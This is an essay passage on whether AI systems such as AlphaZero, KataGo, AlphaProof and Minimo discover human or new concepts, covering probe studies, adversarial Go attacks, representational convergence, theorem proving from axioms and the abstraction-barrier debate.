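*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used probes to look for human concepts inside the network. A probe is a simple formula that estimates a human concept, such as king safety, from the network's internal numbers. AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers. The probe multiplies some of these numbers by individual weights and adds the results.

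The researchers took some concepts from Stockfish's evaluation and wrote 116 more, such as whether one piece attacks two others. For each concept, they fitted probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested them on new positions, scoring them from 0 for no better than guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. They also tried to predict each concept directly from the board, and to predict random numbers from the network, which helped show how much the network itself contributed.

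AlphaZero's network contained many human chess concepts. From the tenth layer onwards, the probe for Stockfish's overall score of a position reached more than 0.75 after 64,000 of the million training steps. Many other concepts became much easier to read from the network after about 32,000 steps.

McGrath and colleagues also used human chess concepts to predict AlphaZero's value estimates at different stages of training. The worth of the pieces became important first, at about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and piece mobility at 32,000 steps and later. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess textbooks. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who had not seen these measurements, compared games between early versions of the program and also noticed that it learned the worth of pieces before king safety.

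This supports Minsky's view that different minds will find the same simple, useful ideas. No one told AlphaZero that a rook is worth more than a knight, but it needed something like that fact to win. However, it played by the same rules as people, and those rules strongly affect which ideas are useful.

AlphaZero's range of first moves in chess narrowed during training, whereas the human range widened over time. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 possible first moves as equally good. It came to favor some over others, until its choices were about as varied as a random pick from seven or eight moves. Part of this remaining variety came from the randomness in its training games. In recorded human games from before 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players only later adopted a wider range of openings.

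A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept, because the probe may be detecting something else that usually occurs with it. McGrath and colleagues stress that they measured correlation, not causation. The probes failed for some concepts, particularly ones involving pawns. For others, such as threats, the scores peaked in early layers and then fell, perhaps because the network had used the information and discarded it.

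The probes' mistakes could also be informative. The probe for Stockfish's overall score made some of its largest errors on 12 positions that it rated much better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish left such captures to its search, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to have accounted for them immediately. But probes can only look for concepts that people have already defined, so finding new ones required a different method.

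### New concepts for four grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not, and to teach them to grandmasters. PNAS published the work in 2025.

The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected. They looked for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger throughout the chosen line than in the rejected ones, or weaker if it represented something AlphaZero avoided. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept.

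Most of these patterns were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another network could learn. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating that concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

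The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's responses to 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then compared how well each set could reproduce each concept. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 would pass both filters.

In the same data, the network's responses in one late layer varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contained something extra, but an independent direction in a network corresponds only loosely to a concept.

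Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four improved. In one example, most players would continue an attack by capturing on the side of the board near the enemy king, but AlphaZero moved its queen back and began to regroup its pieces on the other side. A strong player can understand that plan after seeing it, but would probably not have looked for it.

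According to Schut and colleagues, the new concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that went against traditional chess principles. They suspected that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, and that AlphaZero lacked these associations. That would be a structural difference in Yudkowsky's sense, since the same basic elements are combined differently, but people could learn the new combinations.

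The study resembles a small version of the test in which a machine teaches chemists and then sets them new problems. It supports Deutsch, because the players improved without any change to their brains. But the first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn from a limited set of examples, so any concept too complicated to teach that way would have been discarded before a grandmaster saw it. The discarded candidates don't show that such concepts exist, since many may have been noise or applied to only one position. The human test was also small, and because it compared players with their own earlier answers, some of the improvement could have come from practice.

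The grandmasters learned from examples and did not need names or definitions for the concepts. Asvin G. (2025), in *The Second Machine Turn*, argues that this is possible in chess and Go because the rules are fixed and the useful patterns change little. In mathematics, people keep defining new concepts and building others from them, which is hard to do with a pattern that exists only inside a network. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which applies a similar method to proofs, therefore faced a harder problem than AlphaZero.

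### A weakness that more search did not remove

A program can win nearly every ordinary match in Go and still fail at a basic part of the game. Wang and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training a second program, an adversary, to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned through self-play.

The adversary's best strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround it. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, more than twice as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training, it still lost 973 of 1,000 games.

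KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training. This seemed to work at first. The original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against a newer version playing without search, and none of 400 when that version used search. But after further training, the adversary could beat the new version too. It still used a ring, but formed it at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

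Later versions of KataGo did better but were still vulnerable. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes an adversary that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer then added more of these positions to the training, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo ran 65,536 simulations for each move. The shapes inside the rings varied, but people could have handled all of them easily.

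More speed would not have solved the problem, because the search relied on a network that misjudged the positions it reached. A person can work out whether a group of stones of any shape is safe by applying the rules. KataGo seems to have learned a method that works in the positions common in self-play, where rings of stones are presumably rare. Its developer could add examples of particular rings to its training, but the program did not learn the general rule from them.

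This also weakens the evidence from probes. A probe tested on ordinary games might find that a network has the human concept of a safe group, because that concept and the network's own version agree in nearly all of those games. The difference would appear only if someone deliberately looked for positions where they disagree. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero's chess network, not KataGo, but their warning about concepts that are merely correlated applies to both.

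### Whether separate networks find the same concepts

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues make an argument related to Minsky's: as neural networks grow and learn from more varied data and tasks, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of things. On this view, a photograph of a cake and a sentence about it are two shadows of the same cake.

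Researchers can compare two networks by checking which things each one represents as similar. If both place brownies close to chocolate cake and far from bicycles, the networks share those relations, even if their internal numbers differ. Researchers cannot match up those numbers directly because each network arranges them in its own way.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives two possible reasons for such agreement. One is that training tends to produce simple internal structures, an idea close to Minsky's sparseness principle. The other is that fewer structures work for many tasks than for a single task, so networks with broad abilities have fewer ways to differ.

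Some of the measured agreement between networks may be due to chance. Gröger and colleagues challenged the original evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that larger networks offer more opportunities for chance correlations, which could make them look more alike than they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recalibrated the comparison and still found agreement between image and text models about which things are related. This agreement covered broad patterns as well as close neighbours and generally increased with model capacity, but it was much weaker under stricter measures of distance. Two bakers might similarly agree that a brownie is more like chocolate cake than bread, but disagree about how much more.

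Even strong agreement between networks would not show what their concepts refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose something inside KataGo responds to safe groups and also, wrongly, to certain rings. It could be a faulty representation of "safe", or an accurate representation of "safe or ring-shaped". Two networks with the same fault would agree perfectly, so the paper suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

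These models learn from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, so the concepts they share might come partly from us. AlphaZero is better evidence because it found many human chess concepts without learning from any human games.

McGrath and colleagues also found that human concepts developed in much the same way when they trained AlphaZero again from a different random start. But in a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez, two of four runs strongly preferred one reply for Black, the Berlin defence, and the other two strongly preferred another. The two replies are about equally good, although human players long considered the Berlin defence slightly worse. Misjudging the value of a queen loses games, so training corrected that mistake in every run, but it had little reason to favour one of two equally good replies. Minds that learn separately may likewise share the concepts they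 need and differ where several would work equally well.

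## Attempts to learn mathematics as AlphaZero learned chess, 2018 to 2026

AlphaZero needed only the rules of chess to play it better than any person. Mathematics also has exact rules, since every theorem follows from axioms by fixed steps of logic that a computer can check. A program might therefore start from the axioms and learn mathematics by practising. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, call this imagined program MathZero, a name from the computer scientist David McAllester. It would try to rediscover all of human mathematics from the foundations alone. It would also be a good test of Minsky's idea that different minds find the same simple, useful concepts, because it would never have read a human proof.

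### A proof as a game

Two early programs, rlCoP (2018) and TacticZero (2021), learned to prove theorems by trial and error instead of copying human proofs. But *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) points out that both practised on problems that people had written.

The comparison with chess is easiest to follow in AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025). AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The equivalent of a chess position is a proof state, which lists what AlphaProof may assume and what it still has to prove, and the equivalent of a move is a tactic, a short command that changes the proof state. AlphaProof wins when nothing remains to prove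 and Lean's checker accepts the whole proof.

Let P mean "the oven is hot" and Q mean "the batter is ready". A very short game is to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean, this theorem is P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies".

| May assume | Still to prove | Move |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P | `intro h` |
| h: P ∧ Q | Q ∧ P | `constructor` |
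| h: P ∧ Q | Q | `exact h.right` |
| h: P ∧ Q | P | `exact h.left` |

The first move is to assume that P and Q are true and call this assumption h. The second is to split the goal in two, because proving "Q and P" means proving Q and proving P. The last two moves take Q from the right half of h and P from the left half, which completes the proof and ends the game.

AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic, which encourages short proofs. When a goal splits into parts, only the longest branch counts. The proof above has four tactics but scores −3, because each branch contains the first two tactics and one of the last two. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to reward the program for splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

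The search works much like AlphaZero's, except that the neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it doesn't have to commit to one move at a time as a chess program does, and it can keep all its unfinished attempts open until one succeeds or its time runs out. When a goal splits into parts, AlphaProof has to prove every part, and it works first on the one that looks hardest, similar to the way a chess program concentrates on the opponent's best reply.

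### What chess supplies and mathematics does not

In self-play, the opponent improves whenever the program does, so the games stay challenging, but a theorem does not get harder as the prover gets better. Chess also has a single starting position that leads to all the others, whereas a prover needs a large and varied supply of statements to work on.

The number of possible moves is another problem. A chess player chooses from a short list, but a tactic is a piece of text and can introduce any expression. Hubert and colleagues illustrate this with the tactic `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`. Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and p is the smallest factor of n! + 1 greater than 1. If n is 4, then n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5. For any n, p is a prime larger than n, so there are infinitely many primes. The proof is easy after that move, but the expression n! + 1 does not appear in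 the statement being proved.

Rewards are also rare. Two very weak chess players can still finish a game and learn from the result, but a very weak prover usually runs out of time without learning whether the statement was false, whether it made a wrong move early on, or whether it was one move away from a proof.

Finally, the rules of chess define winning, but the rules of logic determine only whether a proof is correct, not which theorems are worth proving. Mathematicians themselves judged the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, to be worth proving. Poesia and colleagues describe mathematics as a game with intrinsic rewards, meaning that the players have to set their own goals.

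### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof got around most of these problems with human help. Its training had four stages, and a fifth took place when it faced a particularly hard problem:

1. **Pretraining.** The network, which has 3 billion parameters, learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of computer code and mathematical writing.
2. **Imitation.** It then learned from about 300,000 steps in human proofs. These came from Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that people have written in Lean.
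3. **Translation.** A version of Google's language model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced several versions of each, about 80 million statements in all.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network learned from each success.
5. **Training at test time.** For a hard problem, Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variations, such as simpler cases or possible intermediate steps. A copy of AlphaProof practised on them before and while it attempted the original.

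The translations did not have to be accurate for AlphaProof to learn from them. In a check on 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right. Suppose it translates Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and leaves out "above 2". The new statement is false because 2 is not the sum of two primes, but AlphaProof can still learn something by disproving it.

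A scheduling program kept the work challenging for AlphaProof, as an opponent did for AlphaZero. It favoured statements that AlphaProof had solved on some recent attempts but not others. It gave less priority to statements that AlphaProof had mastered or kept failing to solve, but allowed a longer search after failures.

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They measured the computing it used by time on a TPU, Google's AI chip.

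| Computing per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU days, with training at test time | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU days, with training at test time | 58.3% |

Searching 360 times longer, as in the second row, solved only about another tenth of the problems. Training at test time added a similar amount but used 100 times more computing again, so the table alone cannot separate the benefit of extra learning from that of extra computing. The benefit of learning is clearer when earlier and later versions are compared. The fully trained network solved about 30% of the problems with only 300 search simulations per problem, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. Its advantage came from better judgement rather than wider search, as AlphaZero's did over Stockfish.

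AlphaProof's best-known result came at the 2024 olympiad. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof proved three of the five problems, including the hardest of the contest, which only five students had solved. It trained for two or three days on each, far longer than the students had. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. No AI system had reached medal level before. Barkeshli and colleagues note that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in 2025.

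AlphaProof, often described as AlphaZero for mathematics, began its training with human writing and human proofs rather than axioms alone. In the reinforcement learning stage, a tenth of each batch still came from Mathlib. People also wrote the original problems, translated about 2,500 by hand to train the translator, and collected 791 examples to show Gemini how to vary a problem. AlphaProof therefore has more in common with the first AlphaGo, which learned from human games before it played against itself, than with AlphaGo Zero.

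It also worked with a fixed library of concepts. Hubert and colleagues write that research mathematics would require "theory building" (continually adding new concepts), and that giving AI mathematical taste remains an open question.

### Starting from the axioms

Poesia and colleagues tried to do without human examples. Their program, Minimo, began with a language model whose parameters were random, so it had no knowledge of mathematics or any language. They gave it the axioms of one small field at a time: propositional logic, which deals with words such as "and", "not" and "implies"; the arithmetic of whole numbers; or group theory, which studies collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a Rubik's Cube.

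A random model would produce gibberish if it wrote freely, so Minimo builds each conjecture one symbol at a time. At each step, a separate procedure lists the symbols that could come next in a meaningful statement, and the model chooses one. After "2 + 1 =", for instance, it can choose a number but not another equals sign. The result may be false or pointless, but it is always a proper statement.

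Minimo then searches for a proof, using the same language model to estimate which moves are promising. It works in a system that offers a limited list of moves, unlike Lean, where the choice of tactics is unlimited. In the first batches, it proved only about 10% to 20% of its conjectures.

Minimo learns from its failures by changing the goal afterwards. If it tries to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, it will fail, but along the way it may prove that 2 + 1 = 3. It treats that as a proof of a different statement and learns from it. One round of searching can supply hundreds of new true statements this way. Without this method, training collapsed in all three fields, and Minimo ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

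Minimo also has to keep its conjectures difficult. It measures how hard a proof is by how unlikely its own network was to make those moves. If the network gave the three steps of a proof probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, then the whole proof had a probability of

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

If training raises these probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the figure becomes 0.2, and the same proof counts as much easier. In each batch, Minimo labels the least likely 10% of proofs "hard" and the most likely 50% "trivial", and learns to write conjectures to match each label. It then generates conjectures to match the "hard" label. Because the labels are relative to its current ability, the standard for "hard" rises as it improves.

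Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of this, with 200 conjectures in each. The longest proof grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in logic and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. Minimo also got better at theorems it had never practised on, from a logic textbook and a teaching game for Lean. Only the final version could prove that adding m to the number after n gives the number after n + m. This proof needs induction, which means proving a statement for 0 and then showing that if it is true for one number, it is true for the next.

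That is a success for learning from axioms, but on a very small scale, and Minimo's criterion for a good problem soon proved misleading. An early conjecture in group theory was that e = e, where e is the operation that does nothing. By the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was harder to prove than e = e but no more interesting: if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Minimo could not define new concepts or save a theorem for later use, so every proof had to start from the axioms. It could usually make a statement harder only by making it longer. AM, by contrast, could define new concepts but could not prove anything.

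### Theorems as new moves

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) address part of this problem in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, which they presented at a workshop in Seoul. Their program also starts from axioms alone, but it turns some of its theorems into new moves.

It works only in propositional logic, with three axioms and one rule. The rule is that from X and "X implies Y", one may conclude Y. At first the program has four moves, which are to write down one of the axioms or to apply the rule. Even the obvious theorem "A implies A" takes five moves:

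1. Write down the first axiom, A → (B → A).
2. Write it down again, with other letters.
3. Write down the second axiom, (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)).
4. Apply the rule.
5. Apply the rule again.

Each attempt can last only seven moves, so many theorems are out of reach. After a round of training, the program therefore picks some theorems to keep. It first discards any that are special cases of others. For example, "(A → B) → (A → B)" follows from "A → A" by substitution. It then prefers theorems that it has proved before but struggles to prove again, and estimates its chance of success as

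(m + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

where n is the number of recent attempts and m the number that succeeded. A theorem that it proved once in 18 attempts scores 0.1 and is well worth keeping, because from then on it takes one move instead of several. This is chunking, with the difference that the program also stores the full proof and can unpack it.

Over six rounds, the program found tens of thousands of theorems and kept 38. It could prove 9 of 30 textbook problems. GPT-5, a language model from 2025, proved about 7 with one attempt at each, and did better when it could use the 38 theorems. Ota and colleagues do not claim that their program is better than language models in general. A computer can settle any statement in propositional logic by checking every combination of true and false, so the program discovered which truths were useful to keep rather than unknown truths.

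Some of its choices would not have occurred to most people. One theorem that helped GPT-5 was

(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

This is the second axiom with an extra assumption, D, in the middle. It has exactly the form required in some proofs, though it seems pointless. Like AM's "timberline", it is an unfamiliar idea that people can still understand.

Kasriel and colleagues built a similar program in 2025, but they asked a language model whether the program's theorems looked useful. Ota and colleagues improved on this by testing whether the theorems actually helped. They have not yet shown that the method works in richer fields such as set theory.

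### Problems that need a million moves

The need for larger moves is even clearer in work on the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, which dates from 1965 and concerns descriptions of groups. A description lists some basic operations, say x and y, and some combinations of them that amount to doing nothing. If xy and y both amount to doing nothing, then so does x, and the group contains only the operation "do nothing".

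The conjecture is about reaching that conclusion using only a few kinds of move. One is to follow a combination in the list with another from the list, or with that other combination's reverse. Here, following xy with the reverse of y leaves x. The list is now x and y, the simplest possible. According to the conjecture, if the group contains only "do nothing" and the description has as many combinations as basic operations, some sequence of permitted moves always reaches the simplest list.

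This example needs only one move, but Caltech describes problems of this kind that take a million or more. Sergei Gukov, a Caltech physicist and mathematician who led a project on the conjecture, compares them to a Rubik's Cube where the solver can't tell until the very end whether they are on the right path. Extra speed helps little here, for the same reason it helped little with the baker's optional ingredients.

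Gukov's team trained a program with reinforcement learning, starting with easy cases and moving on to harder ones. The program learned to combine long sequences of moves into "super moves". With its help, the team ruled out families of possible counterexamples that had been open for about 25 years, but did not settle the conjecture.

The team's paper, *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (2024), describes the learning more modestly. The trained program outperformed a search that tries all short sequences first, and it solved some cases that a greedy search, which always pursues the option that looks best at the moment, could not. But it did not strictly surpass the greedy search overall.

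A later paper, *The Two-Hump Problem* (2026), explains why good practice problems are hard to find. Giving a solved Rubik's Cube five random turns makes an easy problem, but scrambling the simplest list in the Andrews–Curtis problem produces cases that either are trivial or lead back to known hard ones. Mathematicians have also proved that the number of moves needed for some solvable cases grows faster than exponentially with the size of the problem, so no realistic increase in speed could keep up.

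### Why any mathematician needs abstractions

Barkeshli and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics as a whole. They imagine a vast network of every statement that follows from a set of axioms, with links showing which statements lead to which. Human mathematics is a small part of this network.

Most of the network is worthless. Suppose a program starts with ten true statements and at each step joins every pair from the previous step with "and". Ignoring small factors, it has 100 statements after one step, then 10,000, 100 million and 10¹⁶. All are true, but none adds anything to the original ten.

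Searching such a network for a particular proof quickly becomes impossible. If a prover has b plausible choices at each step and the proof has D steps, a simple search takes about b^D attempts. Working forwards from the axioms and backwards from the goal reduces this to about 2 × b^(D/2). With ten choices and ten steps, that is 200,000 attempts instead of ten billion, but the number still grows exponentially. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate the longest proof that a prover can expect to find as roughly

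log T ÷ (α × log b)

where T is the time available and α is a constant close to 1. This formula separates the benefit of speed from that of judgement. If α is 1 and b is 2, thinking 10,000 times faster adds only 13 steps to the longest proof. If better judgement lowers b from 2 to 1.1, the longest proof becomes about seven times longer.

The other way to go further is to shorten proofs by using definitions and theorems. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in Mathlib takes about 600 lines, but would have a length of about 10¹⁰⁴ if written out in Lean's most basic terms without reusing anything. For a mind 10,000 times faster than ours, working through it would be like us working through a proof of length 10¹⁰⁰, which is still far too long. So even a superintelligence would need layers of abstraction to do mathematics.

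A superhuman mathematician might not need the same abstractions as humans. Each new abstraction shortens some proofs but also adds to the choices at every step, so which ones are worth having depends on the mind using them. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a superhuman mathematician might be satisfied with a two-page explanation of Andrew Wiles's 100-plus-page proof of Fermat's last theorem. They compare the history of mathematics to evolution, which has strict laws but also depends on accidents, and leave open whether AI will develop "alien forms of mathematics".

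### How a machine might judge what is interesting

A program that explores this network needs some way to recognise the few theorems worth keeping. Barkeshli and colleagues propose several measures that do not depend on human taste. One is efficiency,

E = m ÷ l

where l is the length of a statement and m is the length of its shortest proof. A theorem with a short statement and a long proof scores highly, because anyone who can quote it saves a lot of work. Fermat's last theorem would do very well. Minimo's long conjecture about e and g would do badly, as it should.

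But efficiency can also mislead. "The billionth decimal digit of π is 3", if it happened to be true, would take one line to state and an enormous calculation to prove, and hardly anyone would care. A second measure deals better with this case. It counts how much an abstraction shortens everything the program already knows:

saving = old length − length of the abstraction − new length

Suppose 30 proofs each contain the same 50-line argument, for a total of 1,500 lines. Turning the argument into a theorem takes 50 lines, and quoting it in each proof takes one line, or 30 in all. This saves 1,500 − 50 − 30 = 1,420 lines. The digit of π would save nothing, because no other proof needs it. Theorems that connect distant fields might also stand out in the network as bridges.

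These are promising ideas, but nobody knows which measure, if any, a program should try to maximise. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) study systems in which one program invents theorems for another to prove. They show that if theorems are well connected to similar theorems, even a random walk among them can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. In practice, the inventing program tends to drift towards artificially complicated theorems, as Minimo did, so they propose rewarding the program for variety.

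Another approach is to let the program learn what is interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) introduces a system called Fermat, which defines concepts as well as making conjectures. It scores each new item for interestingness, much as AM did. Lenat wrote AM's scoring rules by hand, whereas Fermat searches for a scoring rule that leads to good results in the long run. However, Barkeshli and colleagues explain that it judges those results by whether the system reproduces a given set of goals. Human taste therefore still guides the system, through the goals instead of the scoring rules.

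Barkeshli and colleagues also consider the possibility that all such measures will fail because nothing in the network itself distinguishes human mathematics. Our mathematics might instead reflect our biology, history and physical world. In that case, a program would have to understand people before it could rediscover their mathematics. Without that understanding, it could still find true theorems, but perhaps not ones anyone would want to read.

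### David Silver's case for starting again

David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, believes AI should rely far less on human knowledge. In an April 2025 Google DeepMind podcast, he said that language models are powerful but that going beyond human knowledge would require "our AIs to actually figure things out for themselves". Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, quotes the remark and explains the reasoning behind it. Language models learn from what people have written, and then often from people's ratings of their answers. Expert commentators thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was a mistake, so training on human ratings might have taught it not to play such moves.

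Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. According to an unnamed person cited by Kahn, he wants it to build a superintelligence that discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself. In June 2026 the company arranged to use Google's computing services to develop what *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls "superlearners". By September it was valued at $5 billion and had six new "cofounders", as Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). None of this shows whether the method works outside games, so AlphaZero is still the best evidence for it.

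The argument about ratings is weaker in mathematics, where Lean can check proofs. A correct proof will pass even if it looks absurd to every expert. AlphaProof could therefore learn from human writing at first and later from proofs no person had written. Silver co-wrote the AlphaProof paper, which describes pretraining on text and code as "an essential foundation" for what followed.

Supporters of human data can also point to the results, although the comparison is unfair because the programs ran at very different scales. AlphaProof, which had plenty of human data, solved olympiad problems, while the programs that started from axioms proved textbook exercises in logic and simple facts about numbers. But AlphaProof's reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU days, whereas Minimo worked through only a thousand of its own conjectures in each field. Human proofs that computers can check are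 also scarce, a limit that doesn't apply to programs that make their own problems. Poesia and colleagues mention a collection from five proof systems that totals about 500 megabytes, compared with terabytes of ordinary computer code.

The history of Go supports Silver's view. AlphaGo first needed human games to become strong, but within two years a version without them was stronger. Human mathematics might likewise be a temporary aid that saves a program from years of random moves. In Go, however, every version could count territory to determine the winner. A program that starts from axioms has no equivalent, and more computing might only produce longer versions of e = e. The test is whether such a program, given as much computing as AlphaProof, would come up with something like prime numbers because they were useful.

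## Whether a system trained on human writing can form new basic concepts

AlphaProof learned from human writing before it learned from its own proofs, and language models learn mostly from human writing. Genewein and colleagues use the term "abstraction barrier" for the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human writing cannot get beyond the concepts people already have. Such a system could still combine human concepts in new ways, but it could not add a basic one, as physicists did when they gave "force" a precise meaning.

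If systems trained on human writing can't form new basic concepts, today's models can be superhuman only through speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this barrier is real, but they suspect that models have improved so fast on benchmarks because the benchmarks test knowledge that people have already defined and can check. They think current models inherited concepts such as force and causality from human text and cannot discover them from scratch.

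### A strong claim and a weak one

The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the paper, and it contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that computation alone can never produce a new basic concept, because only a being with experiences can connect symbols to the physical world. The weak claim is that present training methods do not produce new basic concepts, though other methods might.

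Suppose someone has read every cookbook but has never been in a kitchen. She could invent new recipes by combining old ones, but she could hardly notice a property of dough that no author had described. According to the weak claim, AI is in her position and needs direct experience of the world to form new basic concepts. According to the strong claim, a computer couldn't form them even with that experience.

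Genewein and colleagues suggest building systems that form concepts directly from sensor data and test those concepts by acting on the world, a remedy that fits the weak claim. They add that progress would then depend on how fast experiments can be run.

### Lerchner's argument

The strong claim rests on an argument about consciousness. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, reasons roughly as follows:

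1. A concept such as "red" begins with experiences of red things. The mind discards what differs among them and keeps what they share.
2. A computer contains only physical states, such as voltages. These become symbols when someone decides, for example, to treat every voltage in a certain range as a 1.
3. That person, whom Lerchner calls the mapmaker, must already have experiences and concepts.
4. Experience therefore comes before concepts, and concepts come before computation, so computation cannot produce experience.

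Lerchner illustrates the second step with a device that runs through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the series could represent a melody, the same melody backwards or a list of share prices, and nothing in the voltages favours one reading. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) traces these ideas to earlier writers, including John Searle and Alfred Korzybski, who distinguished a map from the territory it describes. It also concludes that consciousness depends on physical processes rather than abstract computation.

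Some programs already sort data into groups without being given the categories, which is an obvious objection to Lerchner's argument. Lerchner accepts that such a program can find what the members of a group have in common, but calls the result a "compressed address" and argues that it becomes a concept only for someone who has experienced the thing itself. Lerchner thinks adding cameras and robot arms would not help, because the program controlling them would still only manipulate numbers.

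This argument makes experience part of the definition of a concept. By that definition, an unconscious machine has no concepts, old or new. Yet language models use the word "red" well enough, so a machine can do useful work with a human concept without experience. The argument needs a further reason why a lack of experience would stop a machine from finding a useful new concept.

Suppose a program sorted thousands of flour samples by how their doughs behaved, found a property that no baker had named, and used it to predict how far each loaf would rise. The property would be useful to bakers whether or not the program had experienced anything. Lerchner correctly points out that a computer simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose, but a computer simulating a mathematician writing a proof does produce a proof. Scientific discovery seems more like producing a proof than making glucose. The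 strong claim about discovery could therefore be false even if Lerchner is right about consciousness, which is the paper's actual subject.

AlphaZero is a partial counterexample to the strong claim, since it arrived at something like king safety without seeing a human game. But people had already divided the game into squares, pieces and legal moves. Collins raises a similar point about BACON, a program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the 1980s. BACON found a pattern in figures that already fitted the laws, and did not have to collect observations or separate data from noise.

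### Whether a collective could get around the barrier

Genewein and colleagues do not think the barrier would rule out superintelligence. Even if every single system stopped near human level, large groups of them might go far beyond it. They cite an estimate that the number of AI instances people can run may grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate a thousand instances would become

1,000 × 25³ ≈ 15.6 million

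after three years. They could work together as a company does, so none of them would need to be a genius.

This is a good reason to think that the barrier would not keep AI harmless or unimportant. It is a less convincing reason to think that AI could form new concepts. If no member of a group can form one, it is unclear why a million members working together could. Human societies built up their concepts collectively over thousands of years, but each of their members could notice something new.

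The gap also matters for the paper's standard of superintelligence, which is outperforming tens of thousands of experts. If a problem required a new basic concept, the experts might find one that the collective would miss. The paper leaves open which kinds of problem large groups could solve.

### From Newton's predecessors to a 1911 cut-off

To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, let alone to quantum mechanics. It would lack calculus, the law of universal gravitation and any theory of electromagnetism.

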